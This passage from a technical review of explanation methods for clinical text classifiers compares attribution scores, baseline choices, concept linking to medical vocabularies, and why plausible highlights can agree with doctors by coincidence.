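| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.80 | 0.54 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
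| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Deletion of one token | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.19 | 0.56 | −1.31 | 0.44 |
| Shapley values | 1.375 | 0.75 | −1.125 | 1.00 |

Every attribution method ranks "sepsis" above "intubated", but the separator's score ranges from 0 to −1.5, and all of these scores are correctly calculated. LRP gives the separator 0 because its vector added nothing to the average, while deletion gives it −1.5 because the logit would be 1.5 higher without it. Someone who reports that a separator "was not important" or "lowered the risk" therefore has to specify which quantity they mean.

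Attribution methods can disagree even when their scores add up properly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input because it sets the limit, while Shapley values split the credit equally between the two. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

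Comparing the sizes of scores from different methods also makes little sense. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to a model trained on German applications for care benefits and warned that the scores are too arbitrary across methods for such comparisons.

### Choices that change the result

After choosing a method, a developer still has to decide what counts as no information. The Shapley values above assumed that an empty note has a logit of 0, or a probability of 50%. The developer could reasonably use the average patient instead, whose logit is about −3.3 in Mu and Chen's mortality data. Changing only the empty note's value to −3.3 gives 2.475 for "sepsis", 1.85 for "intubated" and −0.025 for the separator. The separator changes from strong evidence against death to almost no evidence, although the model and the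 note are the same.

Integrated Gradients usually takes zero vectors as the baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no real text produces such an input, but argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. A baseline can also contain more information than its designer intended. When Şerbetci and colleagues removed every token from the care applications, their model still reached an F1 score of about 0.35, which they attribute to the length of the text.

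The analyst must also choose how to remove a word. Software can delete the word, replace it with a special mask or "unknown" token, or set its vector to zero. In the toy note, a vector of zeros still occupies a position and receives attention. Zeroing the separator's vector raises the logit by 0.67, while deleting the separator raises it by 1.5. Zeroing the vector for "sepsis" lowers the logit by 0.6, while deleting the word lowers it by 0.5.

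LIME scores also depend on how many random samples are used to fit its linear model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this fitting has several sources of uncertainty. Two runs on the same note and the same trained model can therefore highlight different words. This problem is separate from instability under retraining. Using more samples reduces the variation but takes longer.

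An attribution score also depends on whether it explains the model's probability or its logit. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's target for classifiers as a probability, while other researchers explain the logit. In the toy note, deleting the separator changes the logit three times as much as deleting "sepsis", but it changes the probability less than twice as much (0.19 versus 0.11).

### Text unlike anything in training

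Deletion, LIME and SHAP all run the model on text that no clinician would write. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. If so, the score combines the effect of losing the word's information with the effect of unnatural text.

One remedy is to replace the word with a plausible alternative. Input marginalization hides a word, uses BERT to suggest replacements, runs the classifier on each one, and averages the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Pham, Bui and colleagues (*Double Trouble*, 2021) tested it on film reviews, sentence pairs and reading-comprehension passages, and found no evidence that it was better than plain deletion. Earlier support for the technique had come from a test that also used BERT to replace words. When the test deleted words instead, plain deletion did better.

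Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word does little harm, lowering the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. They also found that input marginalization, which replaces the word with words a language model predicts, fails when the original word is easy to predict. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement was almost always the original word and the score was close to zero. The score stayed close to zero each of the three times they randomized the classifier's weights. This would be a serious problem in clinical notes, which are full of set phrases. A language model could probably fill in "heart" in "congestive heart failure" almost every time, so the word would score near zero even for a classifier that depended on it.

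LIME is much more exposed to unnatural text because it removes about half the words in an average sample. Removing that many words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points on the three datasets. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions, LIME became slightly but consistently better at identifying words that a retrained classifier needed, though its highlights did not agree any better with human annotations. Realistic replacements therefore seem worthwhile when a method removes many words, but unnecessary when it removes one.

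### Long notes and word fragments

Şerbetci and colleagues studied 72,680 care applications, most of them too long for a German medical BERT that accepts 512 tokens. When the researchers cut off the text at the limit, the model's average F1 score was 50.1 out of 100, below the 58.9 of a simple model based on word counts. Splitting each text into overlapping segments and combining their vectors raised BERT's score to 65.4. Attribution scores for the truncated model would have covered only the first part of each long application, and a reader who saw no highlights in the rest could easily conclude that it contained nothing relevant.

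When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, their scores also need to be combined. Şerbetci and colleagues added up the scores of each word's pieces, which is sensible for methods with completeness because it preserves the total. They then averaged the scores of neighbouring words to rank phrases of up to three words. Adding up the pieces' scores is less safe for deletion, because removing one piece of "lymphoma" leaves a strange fragment, and the effects of removing the pieces separately need not add up to the effect of removing the whole word.

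In a test that removed each method's highest-scoring tokens, the model's accuracy fell fastest with LRP, and Integrated Gradients was a distant second. But when one of the researchers checked whether the top phrases for each area of daily life belonged there, the best version of each method scored almost the same, 0.86 for LRP and 0.87 for Integrated Gradients.

Computing time also limits the choice of method. Deletion takes one model run per token, or roughly 1,500 runs for an average MIMIC-III summary, but each run gives the logits for every code. Integrated Gradients needs separate backward passes for each code, so explaining 16 codes with 50 points each takes 800 backward passes. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for anything longer than a sentence or two, because 30 words have over a billion subsets. SHAP software therefore estimates them by sampling, which LIME also uses.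 Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) needed under three seconds to run LIME with 5,000 samples on a simple classifier, but about ten minutes on a large image network.

### Two studies of kidney-stone patients

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, examined how LIME behaves on clinical notes. They took 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and trained a ModernBERT encoder to predict whether the stay was longer than the median.

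In one experiment, LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens were removed one by one from each of 20 notes. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two removals and changed little after the third or fourth. Highlighting all ten tokens would therefore give many of them more prominence than they deserve.

They also counted which tokens appeared in these top tens. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent. After they filtered these out, the list featured "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which they call more plausible indicators of clinical reasoning. Filtering is a risky way to improve an explanation because it can remove tokens the model uses. "No" reverses the meaning of the finding after it. A longer stay may well leave more redacted names and dates in the summary, so the model could be using the underscores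 that replace them as a shortcut. Miok and colleagues did not test this possibility, and the filtered list would hide it.

In their last experiment, Miok and colleagues invented a note about a woman with chest pain and made 500 copies with random words masked. The model still gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy that scored 0.778 was little more than a string of fragments. Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that perturb the input. That seems too strong, since the fragments still included "diabetes", "chronic disease" and "nitroglycerin", and the model may respond to those words in isolation. Even before masking, the invented note was unlike the training data, which came only from kidney-stone patients.

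Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried to fix these problems in *TT-XAI*, using the same 467 admissions. They say the notes often exceed 6,000 tokens, so a 1,024-token window would hold about a sixth of such a note. Their software extracts up to 512 key phrases from each note and gives the model these instead of the full text. With a 512-token window, the F1 score rose from 0.665 to 0.767. With 1,024 tokens it rose from 0.690 to 0.743, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Much of the gain may come from drawing the key phrases from the whole note, since the raw text is cut off at the token limit.

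*TT-XAI* also introduces a focused version of LIME that masks only the key phrases and recognized medical terms. On 20 notes from long stays, the researchers removed the top-scoring words step by step and measured the area under the curve of the model's probability. A lower area means the probability fell faster. Focused LIME scored 0.668 and ordinary LIME 0.742. If LIME's scores were exact, restricting the candidates should not help, because ordinary LIME can choose the same words and others. The most likely reason for the improvement is that ordinary LIME has to estimate scores for thousands of tokens from a limited number of samples, so many of its estimates are noise. But focused LIME cannot highlight a token outside its list, so a shortcut in the formatting would probably go unnoticed.

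The human ratings in *TT-XAI* are for a different kind of explanation, in which a generative model wrote reasons for the long stays, with or without the keywords in its prompt. Three specialists rated ten pairs of these explanations for clarity and usefulness. The average was 3.15 out of 5 with keywords and 2.58 without. Most of the gain came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00, while another slightly preferred the version without keywords. The generative model had not made the length-of-stay predictions, so the ratings are evidence of how plausible its explanations are, not of what the classifier used.

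## What linking an explanation to medical concepts adds

Token scores are hard for a doctor to use. A discharge summary can have over a thousand of them, many for word fragments or words like "and". "AKI" and "acute kidney injury" are scored separately although they mean the same condition. Concept linking maps each medical phrase to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so the explanation can be a short ranked list of diseases, drugs and procedures. This is easier to read, but it can make a model look more medically informed than it is, because the medical vocabulary may come entirely from the linking software.

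### Vocabularies and entity linkers

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many medical vocabularies and gives every concept a concept unique identifier, or CUI. The CUI for atrial fibrillation is C0004238, and both "atrial fibrillation" and "a fib" should map to it. One of these vocabularies, SNOMED CT, is a graph of over 340,000 active concepts that range from "adenylosuccinate lyase deficiency" to "patient". Another, ICD, arranges its codes in a tree, with broad groups of diseases at the top and specific diagnoses at the bottom.

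An entity linker is software that finds medical phrases in a text and assigns an identifier to each. MetaMap (2001) and cTAKES (2010) are two long-established linkers. cTAKES labels the parts of speech in a note, picks out the noun phrases and looks them up in a dictionary built from UMLS. Wiegreffe, Choi and colleagues describe cTAKES as the most widely used tool of its kind in *Clinical Concept Extraction for Document-Level Coding* (2019).

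The vocabulary determines how much of a note the linker can cover. When Wiegreffe and colleagues ran cTAKES on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, it matched about 35% of the words to SNOMED CT concepts but only 1.3% to ICD-9 codes. In an average summary of 1,513 words, that is about 530 words for SNOMED CT and 19 for ICD-9.

### From token scores to a ranked list

The usual pipeline starts with token scores from any method, such as attention weights or Integrated Gradients. A linker finds the medical phrases in the note and maps each one to a concept unique identifier (CUI). The software then combines the scores of the tokens in each phrase, merges phrases that share a CUI, and lists the concepts with the highest totals.

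Suppose the tokens in "acute kidney injury" have scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07, and "sepsis" has a score of 0.15. The order of the list depends on how the software combines them:

| Rule | "Acute kidney injury" | "Sepsis" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.25 | 0.15 | acute kidney injury |
| Mean | 0.083 | 0.15 | sepsis |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.15 | sepsis |

The model and the token scores are the same in all three rows. A sum favours conditions with long names, while a mean penalizes them. The boundaries the linker sets also matter. If it matched "kidney injury" without "acute", the sum would be 0.15 and the two concepts would tie.

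Adding token scores to score a phrase, like adding the scores of a single word's pieces, makes most sense when the scores add up to the logit, which attention weights don't. Even then, positive and negative scores can cancel out. Two tokens with scores of 0.30 and −0.28 add up to 0.02, so the phrase seems hardly to matter even though its tokens had strong, opposite effects on the prediction. For attention scores, Burger, Rätsch and Kuznetsova (2023), in *Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs*, suggest ranking broad categories of disease by the 90th percentile of the scores within each category. A category can then rank high because of a few codes with high scores, even if the rest have low ones.

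A ranked list of concepts also leaves out everything the linker did not match. Suppose the scores in the example note add up to a logit of 1.0. The two concepts account for 0.40, and the other 0.60 belongs to unmatched text, which could include template headings, separators, the word "no" and misspelled diagnoses. A doctor who has only the list can't tell whether it covers most of the prediction or very little. Developers could fix this by printing the unmatched total on its own line.

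Text that isn't linked to a medical concept can still be very useful to a coding model. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested versions of CAML, the coding model with separate attention weights for each code. With the full text, its F1 score over all codes was 0.542. When they replaced every word that cTAKES had matched to SNOMED CT with a vector of zeros, the score was still 0.443. When they kept only the matched words, it was 0.430. They call the matched-only score "very close" to the full-text score, which seems generous given a drop of 0.11, although the matched words are only about a third of the text. These results show that a list of linked concepts could omit much of the text that a coding model can use. They don't show that CAML relies on templates, because some of the useful unmatched words are probably medical terms that cTAKES missed.

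### Linking errors

Abbreviations cause some of the worst mistakes. Chaturvedi, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Representation of Sparse Heterogeneous Data for Diabetes Risk Prediction*, found that cTAKES often mapped "DM2" to myotonic dystrophy type 2, an inherited muscle disease, when the clinician meant type 2 diabetes. It also mapped "Plan" to a disease and "today" to a medication. "Plan" is a common heading in clinical notes, so this error can make part of the template look like a medical reason. A developer looking for shortcuts would have recognized the heading but might easily overlook the disease it was mapped to.

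Burger and colleagues found a similar problem with MIMIC-III's respiratory reports, which are mostly forms. Their linker, QuickUMLS, matched the forms' field names to concepts, so nearly every patient with such a report had many of the same concepts. After training, the reports' share of the highest-attention concepts was less than a tenth of their share of all concepts. This is reassuring for that model, but a form that staff fill in only for very sick patients could still be a strong shortcut for predicting death, and its field names would appear in the explanation as respiratory concepts.

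Dictionary lookup also finds "hypertension" in "no history of hypertension". Burger and colleagues use NegEx, a rule-based program from 2001 that looks for negated findings, to mark whether each concept is negated. *Towards Understanding Attention-based Reasoning through Graph Structures in Medical Codes Classification* (Pokaratsiri Goldstein, Amin and Neumann, 2024) used a linker that did not mark negation. One note in the study recorded that the patient had no prior history of hypertension and that pain after a procedure had raised the blood pressure. The linked version kept the hypertension concepts but lost the "no", and the model wrongly assigned the code for essential hypertension. A model that received the full text also gave little attention to "no", so the linker was not the only problem.

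A negation flag would not help with family history. In "mother had breast cancer", nothing is negated, but the disease isn't the patient's. A linker that outputs only the CUI for breast cancer produces the same entry for this phrase as for a patient who has the disease.

Linked concepts can also be too general, which makes them a poor substitute for a coder's decision even when the linker has found the right disease. For example, cTAKES may assign the code for heart failure (428) where the hospital's coder chose acute systolic heart failure (428.21). When Wiegreffe and colleagues used the ICD-9 codes from cTAKES directly as predictions, the F1 score was only 0.088.

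### Adding concepts after the prediction

The pipeline above uses the knowledge base after the prediction, to supply the vocabulary for the explanation. The model computed its logit from tokens, without access to UMLS. Linking the same scores to ICD-9 instead of SNOMED CT would produce a different list of concepts for the same prediction.

If the token scores are faithful, the list can correctly identify which phrases contributed. But it can't show that the model has anything like a concept of acute kidney injury, or that it would respond the same way to "AKI". A developer could test the response by swapping one phrase for the other and comparing the logits. Labels that researchers attach to a network's internal features, such as ICD-10 codes, need similar checks. Agreement between linked phrases and the passages that clinicians mark measures plausibility, so it can't show either of these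 things.

Besides supplying names, a knowledge base can help choose which test cases to run through a model. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) uses the ICD-9 tree this way to explain Doctor AI, a network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the diagnosis codes of past visits rather than from text. The procedure resembles LIME. It finds real patients with similar histories, creates synthetic variations on those histories, and runs Doctor AI on each variation. It then trains a decision tree to reproduce Doctor AI's outputs. The explanation consists of the conditions that the patient meets on the way down the decision tree.

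Finding similar patients requires a measure of how similar two codes are. If we treated every pair of different codes as equally far apart, a broken hand would be as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning. Panigutti and colleagues use the Wu–Palmer score:

similarity(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 2*d*(*L*, *R*) / [*d*(*c*₁, *L*) + *d*(*c*₂, *L*) + 2*d*(*L*, *R*)]

Here *R* is the root of the tree, *L* is the closest ancestor that the two codes share, and *d* is the number of steps between two points. Two codes that are each four steps below the root score 6/8 = 0.75 if they have the same parent, and 2/8 = 0.25 if they share only a chapter one step below the root. Codes from different chapters score 0. The distance between two visits measures how much editing it takes to turn one list of codes into the other, and replacing a code with a similar one adds less to the distance than deleting or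 adding one.

The tree also guides the synthetic variations, which should make them more realistic than random deletions. This addresses the objection that methods like LIME test a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Panigutti and colleagues report that their method produced better explanations with the tree than without it on every measure they tried.

However, realistic test cases can hide which diagnoses Doctor AI uses. If two diagnoses nearly always occur together, most realistic patients will have both or neither. The decision tree could then split on the one that Doctor AI ignores and still reproduce Doctor AI's outputs almost perfectly. Distinguishing the two diagnoses' effects would require some unusual patients who have only one of them.

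Other researchers have also used medical knowledge to explain text classifiers. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data*, use relations between words in an ontology (a structured vocabulary such as SNOMED CT) to choose the samples for building an explanation. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020) combines medical knowledge with a search for sets of terms that reliably occur with a particular output. In both methods, any evidence about the model comes from its outputs, and the medical knowledge affects only which inputs or combinations the method considers.

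Users may trust such explanations even if they don't show what the model uses. *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* tested a prototype for ontology-linked patient data with healthcare providers and found evidence that explanations increased their trust.

### Concepts as the model's input

Concepts can also be part of the model's input. An explanation in terms of concepts can then describe the model's actual computation. If a model receives only CUIs, a row of underscores can't affect its output unless the linker turns it into a concept. But a model can receive a concept without using it, so developers still have to show which concepts affect the prediction.

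Wiegreffe and colleagues added concepts to CAML by mixing two vectors at each position:

*d*ₙ = *β* *φ*(*c*ₙ) + (1 − *β*) *x*ₙ

The vector *x*ₙ represents the word, *φ*(*c*ₙ) represents its concept, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each pair of word and concept. With ICD-9 concepts, the F1 score was 0.5419, against 0.5421 for ordinary CAML. Replacing the matched words entirely with SNOMED CT concepts lowered the score slightly, to 0.533. The paper's explanation is that most concepts in the data matched only one phrase, so the concept's vector carried the same information as the words. The model may well have used the concept vectors, but it performed about as well without them.

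In a second experiment, they trained the network to predict the cTAKES concept for each matched phrase while also learning to assign codes. It predicted the concepts with about 94% accuracy, but its coding F1 was no better than before (0.538 to 0.541, depending on the design). When the two tasks also shared a later layer, concept accuracy was still about 93%, but coding F1 fell to about 0.30. So recovering a medical concept from a network's vectors is not good evidence that the concept helps with the network's main task.

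Pokaratsiri Goldstein and colleagues replaced the whole text with UMLS concept identifiers (CUIs). They used the linker ScispaCy and kept matches with a confidence score of at least 0.7. They compared starting vectors based on how concepts occur together in the notes with vectors based on the relations between concepts in UMLS. Their model, LAAT, uses per-code attention, as CAML does. For the 50 most common codes, it scored an F1 of 59.6 out of 100 with the co-occurrence vectors, 63.4 with the UMLS vectors and 71.0 with ordinary text. A network that passed information along explicit links between the concepts in each note scored 55.6.

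They then compared, in ten notes, the tokens with at least half the maximum attention weight and those an intensive care clinician had marked as relevant. For one code, mechanical ventilation lasting 96 hours or more, the text model gave its highest weight to the word "which". The model with UMLS vectors highlighted "extubation of trachea", which the clinician had also marked, along with "death", "death of relative" and "physiologic". Both models had assigned the code correctly. Pokaratsiri Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the clearer explanations may justify some loss of accuracy.

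That trade looks less attractive partly because some of the improvement in the concept model's explanations was automatic. The model had no concept for "which", so it could not have highlighted the word. LAAT also passes the input through a recurrent network before the attention step, so the weight on a concept may partly reflect its neighbours. The comparison with the clinician measures plausibility and used ten notes and one judge. The concept model's advantage is that it did make its prediction without "which".

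Burger and colleagues built a larger graph for a model that predicts heart failure, readmission and other outcomes from a patient's earlier visits. The graph has 87,445 concepts and 261,212 links from 21 UMLS vocabularies. The model computes a vector for each concept from its neighbours in the graph, then combines the vectors for a visit's diagnoses, medications and note concepts. For heart failure, its area under the ROC curve was 87.2, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. A version with a plain table of learned vectors instead of the graph scored 87.0, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. For length of stay, the graph model improved from 78.9 to 82.2 when its input included concepts from the notes. Vectors that other researchers had learned without a graph, from the records of 60 million patients, reached 82.0 with the same notes.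 The concepts in the notes clearly helped here, while the graph seems to have been mainly a way to get good vectors from much less data.

The graph can also be used to explain how the model represents a disease, but this explanation is easy to misread. "Septic shock" has 9,932 concepts within three links of it. Burger and colleagues used a program called GNNExplainer to reduce these to 23 by choosing the links that best reproduced the model's vector for septic shock. The model computes this vector from the graph alone, and the researchers froze that part of the network before training the network on specific tasks. The explanation would therefore be the same for every patient with septic shock and for every outcome, so it can't show why one patient has a high predicted risk.

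Their masking experiment is better evidence of what the model uses. They hid increasing shares of the input, either at random or starting with the items that had the most attention. Performance fell faster when they started with the high-attention items, so the attention scores identified items that the model's performance depended on. However, they measured this on the pretraining task of reconstructing a visit's diagnoses and medications, and the result may not hold for predicting heart failure.

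Chaturvedi and colleagues trained a network on concept unique identifiers (CUIs) from the notes of 10,621 patients, 826 of whom were later diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each concept. In two example patients, "prediabetes syndrome", "chronic kidney disease stage 5" and "unemployment" counted towards a prediction of diabetes. Because the model receives CUIs, each score applies to one of its actual inputs, but the name beside the score can still be wrong. If "DM2" had a high score, the heatmap would show a muscle disease as a reason to predict diabetes. This would accurately show the identifier the model received, but it would be very confusing for a doctor.

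Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the same concepts. Its five strongest signs of future diabetes included the diabetes drugs metformin, glipizide and Glucophage. The researchers note that the patients received these drugs before their formal diagnosis, and they consider the agreement with medical knowledge a reason to trust the models. But caution is also needed, because the model may partly be finding patients whom doctors already suspect of having diabetes. Linking also failed to merge metformin with Glucophage, a brand of the same drug, so the drug's importance was split between two entries.

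### Codes tied to a passage

A third option is to make the link part of the output. In *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking*, Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) trained BioMistral, a biomedical generative model with 7 billion parameters, to assign an ICD-10 code to each relevant phrase, so that every code comes with a passage for the coder to check. One version takes a single phrase with some surrounding text and outputs the title of a code. Another takes the whole document and copies it out with a code attached to each relevant phrase. In both, the software prevents the model from generating a code title that isn't in ICD-10.

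They tested the models on two collections in which human annotators had marked the evidence for each code: CodiEsp, from a 2020 coding competition, and MDACE, which uses MIMIC documents. The figures are the percentage of phrases that got the right code:

| Version | CodiEsp | MDACE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuned, one phrase at a time | 63.4 | 64.9 |
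| Fine-tuned, whole document | 66.9 | 57.1 |

Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the whole-document version did worse on MDACE because the documents there are longer. Many of the errors were near misses, and the whole-document version picked the right ICD-10 chapter for 88% of phrases in CodiEsp and 90% in MDACE. For codes that appeared at most once in training, the single-phrase version was right 47% of the time on CodiEsp and 37% on MDACE.

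These results depend on someone having already marked the phrases. In a hospital, another program would have to find the phrases first, and its mistakes would add to the model's. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that using marked phrases rules out a strict comparison with the systems in the CodiEsp competition, which had to find the evidence themselves.

Annotators also selected the passage beside each code, so it can't show which part of the document the model would have selected. The single-phrase version receives only the phrase and the text around it, so nothing elsewhere in the record can have influenced the code. In the whole-document version, a code attached to "renal failure" could depend on a drug list several paragraphs away. One way to test this would be to replace the phrase with a different diagnosis, leave the rest of the document unchanged, and see whether the code changes.

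## Explanations that look right by coincidence

A doctor who sees "sepsis" and "acute kidney injury" at the top of a list of concepts will probably conclude that the model based its prediction of death on good medical grounds. The conclusion may be true, but the list is weak evidence for it, because a model that uses no medical knowledge could produce a very similar list (the coincidence objection).

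### The missing premise

The usual inference runs as follows:

1. The highlighted words are medically relevant to the prediction.
2. If the model reasoned medically, the highlights would fall on medically relevant words.
3. Therefore the model reasons medically.

Highlights on relevant words don't prove that the model uses those words, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. The argument also needs the premise that the highlights would fall on relevant words much less often, or not at all, if the model worked in some other way.

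How much a plausible explanation should change our minds depends on how often it would appear even if the model didn't reason medically. Suppose we start out 50% confident that the model reasons medically. If relevant highlights appear 95% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't, seeing them should raise our confidence to about 90%. If they appear 90% of the time even when it doesn't, seeing them should raise our confidence only to about 51%.

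Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, built an attention model to predict sepsis and death. They concluded from the judgments of domain experts that its rationales, the passages or sets of words offered as reasons for its predictions, were informative. Experts can judge whether a rationale is informative about the patient, but not which words a model that made its predictions differently would have highlighted.

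The extreme case is a human-written rationale. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) uses expert-written rationales for the primary site of a patient's cancer, assuming that they are highly plausible but acknowledging that they may not be faithful. An expert who has never looked at a model can write a medically correct rationale for its prediction, but the rationale will contain no information about the model.

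### Agreement by chance

Heatmaps will agree with doctors to some extent by chance, because clinical notes are full of medical vocabulary. Suppose 30% of the tokens in a note are relevant to the prediction and a method highlights ten tokens at random. On average, three of the ten will be relevant. The probability that at least one is relevant is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, so nearly every random heatmap will contain something a doctor recognizes as relevant.

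Now suppose that a concept filter discards punctuation, headings and common words, and that 80% of the remaining tokens are relevant:

| Ten random highlights | 30% of tokens relevant | 80% of tokens relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Average number relevant | 3 | 8 |
| Probability that at least one is relevant | 0.97 | over 0.999 |
| Probability that at least six are relevant | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Both columns show the same model with random highlights, but the explanation usually looks poor without the filter and nearly always looks good with it.

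These percentages are invented, but developers can estimate the real chance level by asking the same judges to rate either random highlights from the same filtered list or explanations of an untrained model's outputs.

The chance level is much lower when "relevant" means relevant to one particular code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) tested coding models on MDACE, the MIMIC records with human-marked evidence for each code. In roughly 80% of cases, the best model's highlights included at least one correct token. Chance can't explain this result, because the marked evidence is only about two tokens long and the documents average about 2,000 words, so even fifty random tokens would include any of the evidence only about 5% of the time.

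The 80% figure still isn't good evidence of medical reasoning. The best model's developers had trained its attention weights to match evidence that coders had marked, so we would expect its highlights to fall on such evidence. The figure also includes explanations for codes that the model failed to assign. The model assigned the correct code in 374 of 586 cases, while about 469 explanations contained a correct token, so at least 95 or so of the matching explanations must belong to codes that it didn't assign. Those highlights may correctly mark words that raised a code's probability, but not enough for the model to assign it.

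### Shortcuts, selected examples and helpful readers

An explanation can also highlight relevant words because they appear alongside a shortcut, as field names do on a form that staff fill in only for very sick patients. If a sepsis form had printed fields for lactate and blood cultures, the explanation would highlight the same words a specialist would look for. But a model that had only learned to recognize the form would give the same high risk to a patient whose lactate was normal.

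*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) attributes some associations to templates and automatically imported data, and these associations fail to carry over to other institutions and later periods. A model can also use the source of a note as a cue. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) addresses training notes drawn from institutions with different proportions of each class, where a model can guess the class from signs of the institution. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) tried to make diagnosis classifiers ignore which caregiver wrote the note by adding training examples that simulate a change of caregiver. Caregivers differ in the medical terms they choose, such as "dyspnea" instead of "short of breath", so the highlighted words could easily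 look clinical even if the model used them to recognize the writer.

Sometimes the cue is a real fact about the patient that doesn't answer the question. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked the generative model Llama-3.1-70B whether social history notes recorded current or past drug use. Among patients with no recorded drug use, it wrongly reported drug use for 66% of those who drank alcohol, currently or in the past, and 29% of the others. Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the 66% to 55%, so these mentions caused some of the errors, but about 70% of the gap between the two groups remained and must have other causes. A highlight on "alcohol" would look sensible to many doctors, since people who misuse one substance often misuse another, even though the word contributed to false reports of drug use.

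*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) also finds that the medical concepts generative models cite for their answers can be relevant without being used. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptom concepts affected the answer, and anatomical concepts had the highest rate, at 31.8%. In one case, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "cardiac anomalies" affected the answer, but "congenital dysmorphic features" did not. All three would look reasonable in an explanation, since unusual facial features and heart defects are both typical of DiGeorge syndrome.

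Highlights are more likely to look right by coincidence when researchers choose which examples to show. In the invented example without the filter, a random heatmap had a 5% chance of at least six relevant highlights out of ten. A researcher who looked through 50 such heatmaps would have a 91% chance of finding at least one that met this threshold. Someone who wants a clear illustration for a paper may choose a note whose highlights make sense without intending to mislead. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing notes at random before they look at the highlights.

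Readers also supply reasoning that the highlights leave out. Beckh and colleagues found "ACE" (from ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs) highlighted together with "hypertension", "acyclovir" with "shingles", and "anxiety" with "depression" for a depression code. Readers can easily think of a medical justification for each pair. But Beckh and colleagues point out that a drug the patient took before admission is a sign of the disease, while a drug that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis doesn't explain it. The highlight is identical in both cases.

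### Plausible rationales from outside the model

The clearest case of plausibility without any connection to the model comes from Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, which the group first released as a preprint in 2025. They compared three kinds of rationale for ICD-10 codes:

- **Entity-level rationales** are phrases from an existing dataset that links passages in discharge summaries to SNOMED CT concepts. The researchers translated the concepts into ICD-10 codes.
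- **Generated rationales** come from a large language model. The researchers gave it a note, a code and the code's description, and asked it to select the related passages.
- **Attention rationales** are the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights for a code in CAML, LAAT or PLM-ICD, a transformer with per-code attention.

To provide human evidence for measuring plausibility, an annotator with a medical degree marked 5,391 passages in 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and a second annotator repeated some of the work on 13 of the summaries. Their agreement had an F1 score of only 53 out of 100 for tokens and 32 for whole passages, so nobody should expect an explanation to score near 100.

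The plausibility scores below are F1 scores for overlap with the human evidence in 64 summaries. The scores in the last column also count the right word in the wrong place as a match.

| Source of the rationale | Same word, same place | Same word, any place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5-Pro | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| Entity links | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| LAAT attention | 5.0 | 7.2 |
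| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| CAML attention | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2-Flash produced the most plausible rationales without predicting any of the codes. The researchers gave it each code and asked for supporting text, so its answer could not depend on how CAML or PLM-ICD would have reached that code. Doctors would probably find Gemini's passages convincing if they saw them next to PLM-ICD's predictions, but would learn nothing from them about how PLM-ICD chose the codes.

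Plausibility can also rise without any change to the coding model. When Li and colleagues added examples of human-marked evidence to Gemini's prompt, which showed it what annotators tend to mark, its token score for the hypertension code rose from 27.0 to 53.8. The annotators' choices can also be medically wrong. For the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, the marked evidence included aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs.

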